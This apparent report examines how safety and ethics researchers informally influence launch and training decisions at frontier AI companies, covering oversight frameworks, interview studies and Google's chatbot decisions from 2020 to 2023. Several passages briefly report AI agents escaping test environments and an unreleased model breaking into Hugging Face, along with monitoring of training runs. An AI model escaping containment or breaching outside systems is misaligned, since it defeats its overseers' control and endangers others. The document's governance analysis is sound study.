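# Informal influence of safety researchers on decisions at frontier AI companies

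## What informal influence means inside an AI company

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. All three employ safety researchers, who test models for dangerous abilities, study whether models behave as their developers intend, and build safeguards against misuse. Few of them can stop a launch or a training run, but they object, advise and organise, and sometimes a launch is delayed or a rule changes afterwards. It is harder to establish whether the researchers caused the change. Eight documented cases between 2020 and late 2026 are relevant to this question.

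An embedded safety researcher is someone a frontier AI company employs to study or reduce the risks of its models. "Embedded" can also describe outside assessors who work on site. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations evaluate the company's models and monitoring on site. Those assessors work for other employers, so they can leave the pilot without losing a job at OpenAI.

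Formal authority is the power, written into a role or policy, to approve, delay or block a decision. Informal influence is any effect on a decision that does not come from that power. The same person can use both. An executive who refuses to sign off a model uses formal authority, but an executive who talks a colleague out of a training method over lunch uses informal influence. Advisory committees can also combine the two. A policy can give a committee a formal right to be heard but leave the decision-maker free to ignore its recommendations, so the committee can affect the decision only by persuasion.

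### Who decides

Three kinds of decision matter: when a model launches, how the company trains it, and which practices become normal.

Launches have the clearest rules. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from several departments reviews the test results, judges whether the safeguards suffice and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leadership can also act without the group, since the policy expressly denies the group any ability to "filibuster".

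The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the CEO. OpenAI (2025) dates its formation to May 2024 and gives it oversight of major model releases. Later in 2024, with *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision, so people outside the research teams have real power to block decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and otherwise refers readers to the 2025 decision rules.

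Those rules may not last, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The staffing behind them is also in dispute, including the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but the company says it still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

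Anthropic gives one safety role more power. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 2026 has the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment or development plans that follow from it. The officer's duties include approving these decisions, so on paper the officer can block them. Two co-founders have held the post, Sam McCandlish and, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan, so the veto belongs to a founder rather than to a researcher lower in the company. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees, must also approve when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that rivals' models already pose.

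In the 2020–2023 case, Google's review teams assessed research papers and products before release, but executives above them could overrule them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) credits another body, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It also mentions Google's external advisory council on AI, which the company shut down a week after announcing it. Google DeepMind's current safety framework sets conditions for halting deployment and development. These conditions bind the company to a rule, but they do not by themselves settle whether a reviewer who thinks one has been met can force a halt.

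Safety policies cover training decisions somewhat less than deployment decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches "Critical" capability, the higher of its two thresholds.

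OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes new automated monitoring of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This comes close to giving working staff formal authority, but only in one narrow circumstance. The requirement does not cover pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. It also does not help a researcher who worries that the company is moving too fast.

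Specific people and bodies are responsible for changes to a company's written practices. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the scaling policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations. Much of daily practice never goes through these procedures, including which tests a team runs by default, how many days it allows for them, and how bluntly it writes up a bad result. Embedded researchers probably have the most influence over these habits, which are also the hardest for outsiders to see.

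### Six channels

Objections are most effective before a plan is settled, so it helps staff to learn of plans early. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, walked employees through three proposals the industry had discussed for pacing AI development. Staff who attended could argue about the proposals while they were still under consideration. Some access to information is set out in writing. OpenAI's employees may request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and Anthropic commits to sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. But Anthropic's commitment covers final reports, so it helps staff argue about later decisions more than the current one.

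Researchers also produce the evidence that others rely on. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company based this on internal evaluations, and it responded by slowing development, adding safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical, the first to receive that rating. Test results have the most influence when a rule already sets the response. Here, the framework already required stronger safeguards for a dangerous model, so the evaluators did not have to argue for them.

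Trust attaches to a person or group rather than to a finding. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, has a charter, but the CEO decides how much weight its recommendations carry. Boards also depend on trust. Schuett and colleagues point out that many directors work part-time and get their information from management. An independent ally inside the company can tell directors what management leaves out, but usually can't force them to act.

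Whoever writes the first draft of a policy or test settles much of its content, because later readers tend to amend a draft rather than start again. At Anthropic, internal experts conduct the risk assessment and draft the report, colleagues comment on it, and the CEO and the officer approve it. The scaling policies show how far a draft can spread. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic is crediting itself with this claim, and competitors facing the same public worries might have written something similar anyway.

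A threat to leave has force when the company would struggle to replace the person. Schuett and colleagues note that employees could threaten to leave if the company violates its own ethics principles. Their clearest example of people who actually left comes from outside the frontier companies. Axon, which makes tasers, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The resignations effectively ended the board, and the members who had left could no longer influence the company by threatening to leave.

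Researchers who go public take their argument to an audience that management does not control. At a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that this came after resignations and after widely shared warnings from former researchers. It also came after disclosures that AI agents had broken out of their test environments, so it is hard to say how much the former researchers contributed to Altman's interest in a pause.

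### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation, or customers of a declining firm, can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. When someone leaves, management learns that they are unhappy but may have to guess why. Voice conveys more information but takes more effort, and it can go on for years without result.

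The option of exit can both strengthen and weaken voice. Voice carries more weight when the speaker could credibly leave, but where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses the critics it most needs. In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps some of them there long enough for voice to work. Both effects are plausible in AI, where a safety researcher can often find another well-paid post within weeks. The 2024 departures from OpenAI's Superalignment team and the founding of Anthropic both raise the question of whether exit strengthens or weakens safety researchers' influence. Schuett and colleagues cite reporting that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about commercialisation. Their departure removed critics from OpenAI and created a competitor to it.

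Four of the six channels (early knowledge, evidence, trust and drafting) are forms of voice. A threat to leave is voice backed by the possibility of exit. Going public is voice if the speaker still works at the company and exit if they have left, and former staff can speak only if their contracts let them. Anthropic's policy rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

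### Deciding whether an objection mattered

Every case raises the same four questions: who objected, through which channel, what the company decided, and what else could explain the decision. Answering the last question requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if the staff had not objected or had not been there.

Astra shows how much the fourth question can weaken a claim of influence. No public objection by a named employee preceded the August slowdown. Evaluators supplied evidence, and OpenAI slowed development, but the framework required safeguards at that capability level whoever ran the tests. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing, and OpenAI names both the breach and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. The testing clearly mattered, but a different team with the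 same tests might have reached the same result, so we can't conclude that any particular tester made a difference.

Timing alone is weak evidence of influence. A document from before the decision that shows leadership leaning the other way is much stronger evidence, and so is an admission by a decision-maker who had something to lose by making it. The best comparison would be a rival company that faced the same commercial and legal pressure but had no objectors, though such pairs are rare.

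### Why the public record is skewed

Outsiders see only what someone chose to reveal, so even careful study of each known case can't correct for the cases that are missing. A researcher who loses an argument has a reason to talk about it, particularly after resigning, while one who wins has a reason to stay quiet, because they still have to work with the people who gave way and may want their help again.

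Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that safety staff raise 100 objections, 30 succeed, and a failed objection is five times as likely to leak as a successful one.

| Outcome | Objections | Chance of leaking | Public cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Succeeded | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Failed | 70 | 50% | 35 |
| Total | 100 | | 38 |

Three of the 38 public cases, or about 8%, are successes, compared with a true success rate of 30%. The 10% leak rate for successes affects this share only through its ratio to the leak rate for failures. If *p* is the true success rate and failures leak *k* times as often as successes, the share of successes among public cases is *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)). Nobody knows *k* for AI companies, so nobody can work backwards from a count of published cases to the true rate. Interview studies can recover some of the quiet successes because they reach people who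 never went to the press.

Companies also publicise their own caution, which biases the public record in the opposite direction. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. As Constantin stresses, the monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. In the invented example, if the company announces 12 of the 27 successes that never leaked, the public record holds 15 successes in 50 cases, which happens to match the true rate of 30%. If it announces all 27, the record shows 30 in 65, or 46%.

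Announcements can also mislead, because a company may advertise restraint that no employee had to argue for, or that the law or a shortage of computing power would have imposed anyway. It may also announce a policy and not follow it, which organisational researchers call decoupling. A published rule is evidence that somebody won an argument about its wording, but it takes separate proof to show that the rule changed a launch or a training run.

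## What interviews with corporate AI ethics staff found

Most of the detailed interview research on informal influence covers AI ethics staff at technology companies, who check products for bias, harmful content and similar problems. Embedded safety researchers worry more about severe misuse and loss of control, but both groups usually have to persuade someone else who makes the decision.

### Three studies

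For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150 professionals, many of whom declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 US-based staff at eight companies between February and July 2023 for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). They wanted to know whether ethics work changed products, so they left out researchers who had no contact with product teams.

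Companies rarely let outsiders sit in on sensitive meetings, so Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, used a card game instead. Their 16 participants came from three corporate teams and one activist collective, and the members of each group already knew one another. Players matched an automated technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a user or event, such as a blind customer or random crashes, and discussed what could go wrong. Each group played for 90 minutes, and 15 participants then gave individual interviews comparing the game with ethics discussions at work.

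All three studies are small and none used a random sample, so they can show how influence works or fails but not how often it does either. They also rely almost entirely on ethics staff's own accounts.

### Deciding whether to speak

Somebody has to raise a concern among their own colleagues before it can reach a product team. Widder and colleagues use the phrase "license to critique" for the sense that criticism is acceptable in a given discussion. In their interviews, this license depended on the topic and on who was present.

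Staff ruled topics out by calling them out of scope, without having to say that a concern was wrong. They found it easier to discuss how to fix a feature than whether to build it. When one participant brought up the climate impact of large language models, colleagues had orders to use the models and saw nothing to discuss. Time pressure narrowed the conversation further, since engineers could dismiss an unlikely harm as an edge case. Even the companies' own ethics tools narrowed it, because they limited staff to a fixed list of questions about the system they were working on.

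Managers made people more careful about what they said. One participant talked during the game about surveillance software on company laptops, but said she would not raise worker exploitation with managers present. Status among colleagues also mattered. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she would wonder whether the mistake was hers. One team that played with its manager reported no such restraint, so a team's habits can apparently offset the effect of hierarchy.

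Another woman had been told that she was too negative at work, and now voices disagreement only on the issues she feels most strongly about. Objections that people hold back in this way don't appear in a company's internal records, so even a researcher with full access to those records would undercount the staff's concerns.

Players spoke more openly in the game because no real decisions depended on it. One told teammates for the first time about working on a robot that had killed its operator, although the team regularly discussed safety. Widder and colleagues doubt that such conversations change products directly, since participants became guarded again once a real project was at stake. They see more promise in players learning which colleagues share their worries, because those colleagues can be allies when a real decision comes up.

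Speaking up can also damage a career, and Ali and colleagues found that individuals bore most of that risk. If a company has no procedure for delaying a product on ethical grounds, whoever asks for the delay is personally responsible for it. An interviewee they call Dave had started the ethics work at one company and then left. He expected to be the person who spotted a problem just before a launch and had to act as whistleblower, without protection or enough seniority to make the decision. Interviewees said that people from marginalised backgrounds faced this pressure more often, partly because their own experience of discrimination made them feel they had to speak up.

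### Getting a hearing from the product team

Ethics staff usually lack the control that product managers have over the budget and the schedule. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had been on a team with its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to look around the company for products to work on.

Ethics staff therefore depend on acquaintances to learn about upcoming work. Dave used to ask around about who had the most influence on a product team, then work out who needed to be in the room when he presented results. Another of Ali's interviewees, Ayesha, described having to message engineers often enough to get the work done but not so often that they tired of her. Most product teams were friendly, but they resisted recommendations that threatened their launch dates.

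How much ethics staff can see also depends on goodwill. Some product teams withheld release dates from them. At one company, ethics staff could not get access to the product as customers would experience it, so they wrote scripts to collect its outputs.

Consulting ethics staff late does the most damage. Product teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before the planned release. By then nobody wanted to collect new data or change the design, so only quick patches were left. One company added a blocklist before a series of public demonstrations, and the blocklist broke other systems.

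The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could talk at length about finding and measuring problems, but often admitted that they had little insight into how product teams made final decisions after receiving their findings. If the people who raised a concern don't know why a decision was made, their belief that they did or didn't influence it is weak evidence.

In one clearer case, an ethics team asked for restrictions on certain sensitive inputs and outputs before the release of a generative AI product. The product team refused to cut a feature it saw as exciting. After some back and forth, it kept that feature but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. This is about the strongest evidence in these studies that an ethics team's request changed a product, though the account comes from only one side.

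### Why measured harms persuade more

Product teams work towards metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and their members' promotions depend on those metrics. A team can weigh a measured harm against the expected gain, but a speculative harm has no agreed size or probability, so a busy team may count it as zero. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that an ethical worry compares poorly with a promise to raise the main metric by 20% by the end of the quarter.

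The burden of proof falls on the person who wants to slow things down. James, a PhD student interviewed by Ali and colleagues, interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. The team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by limiting engagement. James never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before. Teams that prevent harm face a similar problem, because it is hard to prove to whoever sets next year's budget that the harm would have happened.

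Measuring a problem is also less threatening than fixing it, because a fix may delay the launch or weaken a feature. One ethics team got its fairness metric built into the system its company used to compare versions of a product. A participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Engineers who tried fairness tools sometimes asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and nobody could tell them.

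Ethics staff get round this by presenting their concerns in terms their colleagues care about. Kate, another of Ali's interviewees, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Citing legal risk works even better. One person in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said that a single lawyer who says regulation requires a change can override any amount of disagreement among executives. Companies also briefly give ethics staff more control when bad publicity threatens.

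Concerns that can be translated into product quality, legal compliance or crisis response go forward, and the rest tend to stall. This limit gave *Minimum Viable Ethics* its title. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if an issue carried no legal risk in the near future and fixing it would hurt the product, there was almost no way to start the work. Some staff stop proposing such work because they expect it to be rejected.

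### What a release process adds

A release process makes ethics review compulsory before launch. At companies with an established process, product teams had to document risks and test results, and named reviewers decided which problems the team had to fix before release. The ethics review took place alongside existing reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. Product teams knew to expect it and had to consider possible harms beforehand. Ethics staff no longer needed a personal contact on the team to have their concerns heard.

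These processes often came about through informal influence. Some began as optional, with ethics staff "banging on virtual doors" to persuade product teams to take part, and became compulsory once leaders backed them. Much of the persuasion therefore happened before the launches it affected, so someone studying one of those launches might see only that the team followed a rule.

Still, formal processes do not guarantee that staff's findings will affect a launch. One company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but it told an applied scientist who joined a high-priority launch three months before the shipping date that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think".

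Ali and colleagues explain such cases with the theory of decoupling, which sociologists developed in the 1970s to account for organisations that adopt formal structures to look legitimate. Later researchers distinguished two kinds. In policy–practice decoupling, a company announces a review but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, the company carries out the review faithfully, but the review does little to achieve its goal. A compulsory release process reduces the first kind but may not reduce the second. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to means–ends decoupling because its results are hard to measure.

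They also found signs that ethics teams were isolated from the rest of the company. They wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six replies from personal contacts are weak evidence, but a director they interviewed gave a similar impression. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

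The same distinction applies to frontier companies' scaling policies. Proof that a company ran the tests it promised rules out the gap between policy and practice, but ruling out the gap between means and ends requires showing that a bad result could have changed the launch.

### What happens when budgets shrink

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed staff during a period of layoffs, and several participants lost their jobs shortly before or after taking part. Ethics teams cost money and own no product that brings in revenue, so they are easy to cut. One participant said their work could be "wiped out overnight". At one company, a high-level ethics employee lost their job and a volunteer informally took over some of the work.

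Ethics teams that survive also lose influence. Product teams under pressure to earn money stop cooperating with work they consider optional, and ethics staff ask for less because they expect to get less. Support from a senior executive can protect a team, but only while that executive stays in the job and stays interested.

Reorganisations do similar harm, even without layoffs. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out which projects earlier staff had tried. Each reorganisation can break the personal ties that ethics staff use in place of authority. A required review or a tool built into the company's systems is more likely to survive, so ethics staff have good reason to turn personal influence into written procedure while the relationships last.

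### Frontier safety researchers

Little research published in 2025 or 2026 is based on asking safety staff at frontier companies how they affect decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* includes a survey of companies, rather than their staff, about whistleblowing policies and safety teams. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has prepared an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The survey covers what stops people from speaking up and how their employers evaluate concerns, and AIWI has promised a report.

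Earlier work measured employees' concerns more than their influence on decisions. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) covered a US government-commissioned report that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues described how heavily the AI safety community relies on trust and reputation. But according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, so their findings apply only indirectly to decisions inside companies.

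*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) has the best recent evidence on what staff at frontier companies feel able to say. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier companies and four who had left one. Those still at the companies described regular discussion of AI systems that improve themselves, and said leaders encouraged it. One was impressed that leaders raised concerns about such systems unprompted. Academics were more likely to fear that talking about them would make them look like cranks.

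A speculative harm that a social media product team might dismiss is therefore a normal topic at a frontier company, and safety researchers probably need less courage to raise it. However, only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and they did not study whether these discussions changed any decision. Leaders may also be more willing to debate the distant future than to hear an objection to next month's launch.

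The findings about launch pressure probably apply better to frontier AI companies. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming, which means attacking a generative AI system on purpose to find its failures. Testing often began after the product was finished and just before its release, a delay that US ethics staff also complained about. One tester said leaders became furious and ordered the attacks stopped because they wanted the defending team to win. These testers were 26 years old on average, and more than half had under a year's experience, so they had much less standing than a senior researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI. But a finished product and a fixed release date also limit what senior researchers can change.

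The findings on product teams fit some safety researchers poorly. Ahlawat and colleagues excluded people who only do research. A frontier safety researcher may invent a training method that the company adopts because it makes the model more useful, and so has more to offer than objections. Some safety researchers also know the founders personally and would be hard to replace, advantages that few of the ethics staff in these studies had. Frontier companies have also set more thresholds in advance, as the Astra case showed, so their evaluators less often face the engineer's question about what score is high enough.

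A well-known, highly paid safety researcher can find another job more easily than Dave could, but may have much more to lose by leaving on bad terms. AIWI advises insiders to get legal advice before raising a concern, even internally, because the right course depends partly on what they have signed.

Formal protection has improved on paper. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, 2026, OpenAI asks staff to escalate good-faith safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not resolved. The policy's definition of retaliation includes deliberately isolating someone for raising a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who tells a researcher to be less negative could plausibly claim that exception, and the researcher might then save objections for the worst cases, as the woman in *Power and Play* did.

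## Google's chatbots before and after ChatGPT, 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2022, Google refused several times to release a chatbot that its researchers had built, partly on safety and fairness grounds. In March 2023 it released a successor, Bard, although two of its product reviewers had advised against it. Comparing these decisions helps show what the reviewers' influence depended on, because the same company made them about closely related technology. Most of the details come from current and former employees who talked to reporters in spring 2023, many of them anonymously.

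### Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began a chatbot as a side project in about 2018, and Google first described it publicly, under the name Meena, in a 2020 research paper. The team asked to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. His account appears in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation.

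Google adopted those seven principles after employees objected in 2018 to Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract to identify potential drone targets. Google also dropped the project and promised not to use its AI in weapons. If executives took the principles seriously when they turned Meena down, the protesters had some influence on that decision, though few of them could have known about the chatbot.

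Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, later joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas looked for ways to build it into Google Assistant, and the Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives still would not allow a public demonstration. When the two prepared to leave, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked them to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which makes role-playing chatbots. Shazeer and De Freitas wanted to speed up a launch, whereas safety staff usually want to slow one down, but both groups rely on the same informal channels. Although the two had a working product and skills that Google wanted to keep, the prospect of losing them did not change the decision against a release.

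A Google spokesman said that their work was interesting at the time, but that a research prototype is a long way from a reliable product that people can safely use every day. He added that Google has to be more thoughtful about releases than smaller startups. He also said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years, but he did not say how much the reviews contributed to those decisions.

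Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had concluded that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, may have accidentally stopped one release. According to Lemoine, Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but decided against it after his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. Google fired him that year after he published conversations with the chatbot. It says that his concerns lacked merit and that he broke its employment and data-security policies. If Lemoine is right about the conference, a claim that Google considered baseless helped stop a launch, which would suggest that executives worried about embarrassment at least as much as about the strength of an argument.

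### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research team. In late 2020, Google blocked them from publishing a paper warning that large language models, the technology behind LaMDA, could produce abusive or discriminatory text. Executives demanded that Gebru retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. As Fortune (2021) reported, Gebru said Google had fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google also said the research was not rigorous enough. Mitchell's job ended in February 2021, after Google accused her of violating its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account.

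More than a dozen current and former employees described these exits as a turning point, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Samy Bengio, who had overseen both women's work, later left for a competitor, as did several other researchers. Google reorganised the team and promised to double its AI ethics staff. But one former employee said managers discouraged work on fairness so persistently that it affected a performance review. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former researcher, called it "a scary time". Ethics staff had to say when a product was not ready, but worried that they might lose their jobs for saying so.

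The exits probably resulted from existing trouble and also caused more. The Star's *Google ethical AI group’s turmoil began long before public unravelling* (2021) dates the team's difficulties to at least two years earlier, when staff were already in dispute with Google over how it handled allegations of harassment, racism and sexism.

In January 2022, Google's reviewers asked El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time employee and university professor, for substantial changes to a paper on the security and privacy risks of the largest models. He refused, published it through École Polytechnique, and resigned in 2023, complaining of "research censorship". Google was keeping LaMDA from the public while restricting its researchers' warnings about such models. Concern for its reputation would explain both policies. If Google had mainly been acting on its researchers' safety concerns, it would have had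 less reason to stop them from publishing.

### The Bard review

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's senior leaders had declared a "code red". Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the research and safety executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council and told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group that checked products against the AI principles, attended the meeting and later described it to her staff. In a recording of that talk, she quoted Walker as saying, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today, describes the recording.

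Gennai also told her group that month that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored products on their readiness for launch in several categories. Child safety still required 100%, but she thought "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness. The number she gave Google's reviewers, within weeks of a competitor's launch, lowered the standard. Engineers at other companies had asked ethics staff for this kind of number and never got one.

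Google's leaders had many warnings about Bard. Employees who tested it reported that its instructions for landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its scuba advice could kill someone. In February one employee posted a message in an internal group asking the company not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

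In March two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

Gennai gave the Times a different account. She said that because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' place to weigh in on whether to proceed, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. By this account, she passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided that a "limited experimental launch" was appropriate, with continued pretraining, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers. Google said that it had released Bard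 as a limited experiment because of these debates, and that responsible AI remained a top priority. Gennai later added that Bard was a preview and that such review steps were not typical for demonstrations. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* quotes an anonymous former colleague who rejects that explanation.

The two sides' accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Gennai's view that reviewers should not have made a recommendation is consistent with her having removed one. She could also have added risks to the list while rating the existing ones as less severe. Neither newspaper established whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers had advised them to block the launch. If they did not, the objection never reached anyone with the power to act on it.

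Because Google called Bard an experiment, reviewers could list its risks but could not advise against releasing it. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if Google called it an experiment. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google Cloud and a few sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Google therefore lacked the compulsory release process that ethics staff at some other companies described.

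In its statement, Google gave internal critics some credit for the limits on the launch. Fortune (2023) reported that Google capped how much users could interact with Bard and kept it on a site separate from its search engine. But leaders had settled on the "experiment" label by December, about three months before the reviewers submitted their evaluation. Microsoft had also limited conversations with its Bing chatbot in February, after users reported unhinged replies, so Google had a recent example to copy. The March evaluation probably had little effect on these limits, though years of earlier argument may have contributed.

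### What changed between the two decisions

ChatGPT is the most likely explanation, and the evidence for it goes beyond timing. At Walker's meeting and in Gennai's talk on fairness scores, both between the launches of ChatGPT and Bard, leaders asked reviewers to accept more risk before the reviewers had assessed the product.

Bard might also have been a better product than Meena. Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. But it also said it wanted to get Bard to testers, even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about the technology. That reason has more to do with the market than with the product, and the reviewers who examined Bard still thought it was not ready.

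Concern for its reputation probably explains much of Google's earlier caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that large technology companies had been nervous about public chatbots since 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into offensive replies. People familiar with Google said that executives feared for its reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Once ChatGPT had attracted an estimated 100 million monthly users despite its errors, releasing a flawed chatbot looked less embarrassing and having none looked worse.

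At Google's 2023 antitrust trial, executives testified that the company had moved slowly because the technology was dangerous. The US Department of Justice argued that Google had been well ahead and had held back to protect its search monopoly (Alba and Nylen 2023), and pointed to how quickly Google launched AI tools once Microsoft began competing. Both sides were trying to win a case. The speed of the launch suggests that the technical obstacles were smaller than Google implied, but it can't show whether Google had been protecting its users, its image or its monopoly. The monopoly explanation also fits poorly with Google's refusal to let outside researchers use the chatbot, as De Freitas and Shazeer had asked, since that would hardly have threatened search.

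The departures of Gebru and Mitchell may have weakened the opposition to Bard. In 2023, ethics employees told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. But the departures can't explain the change by themselves, because Google kept refusing to release LaMDA for more than a year after both had left.

Microsoft is a useful comparison because it released a chatbot under similar pressure without having gone through the Gebru dispute. Its ethicists and other employees had warned in writing, about ten months before Google's reviewers did, that such a chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking, but Microsoft launched one anyway. Its push into AI, however, began before ChatGPT came out. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, started pressing every product team to adopt AI in the summer of 2022, after previewing OpenAI's newest model, and in October, still before ChatGPT, the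 company moved most of its Ethics and Society team into other groups. Commercial opportunity can evidently override ethics staff even before a competitor launches anything. At Google, the competitor's launch seems to have made the opportunity urgent.

Reviewers may have had real influence over Meena and LaMDA, but only while Google had little to lose by waiting. ChatGPT made the timing of a release matter much more to the company. Alternatively, executives may never have wanted to release either chatbot and cited the AI principles because they were convenient. Evidence that leaders favoured a release until reviewers objected would support the first explanation. The closest evidence on record is Lemoine's story about the 2022 conference, but he was not a reviewer.

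### Google's launch review in 2025 and 2026

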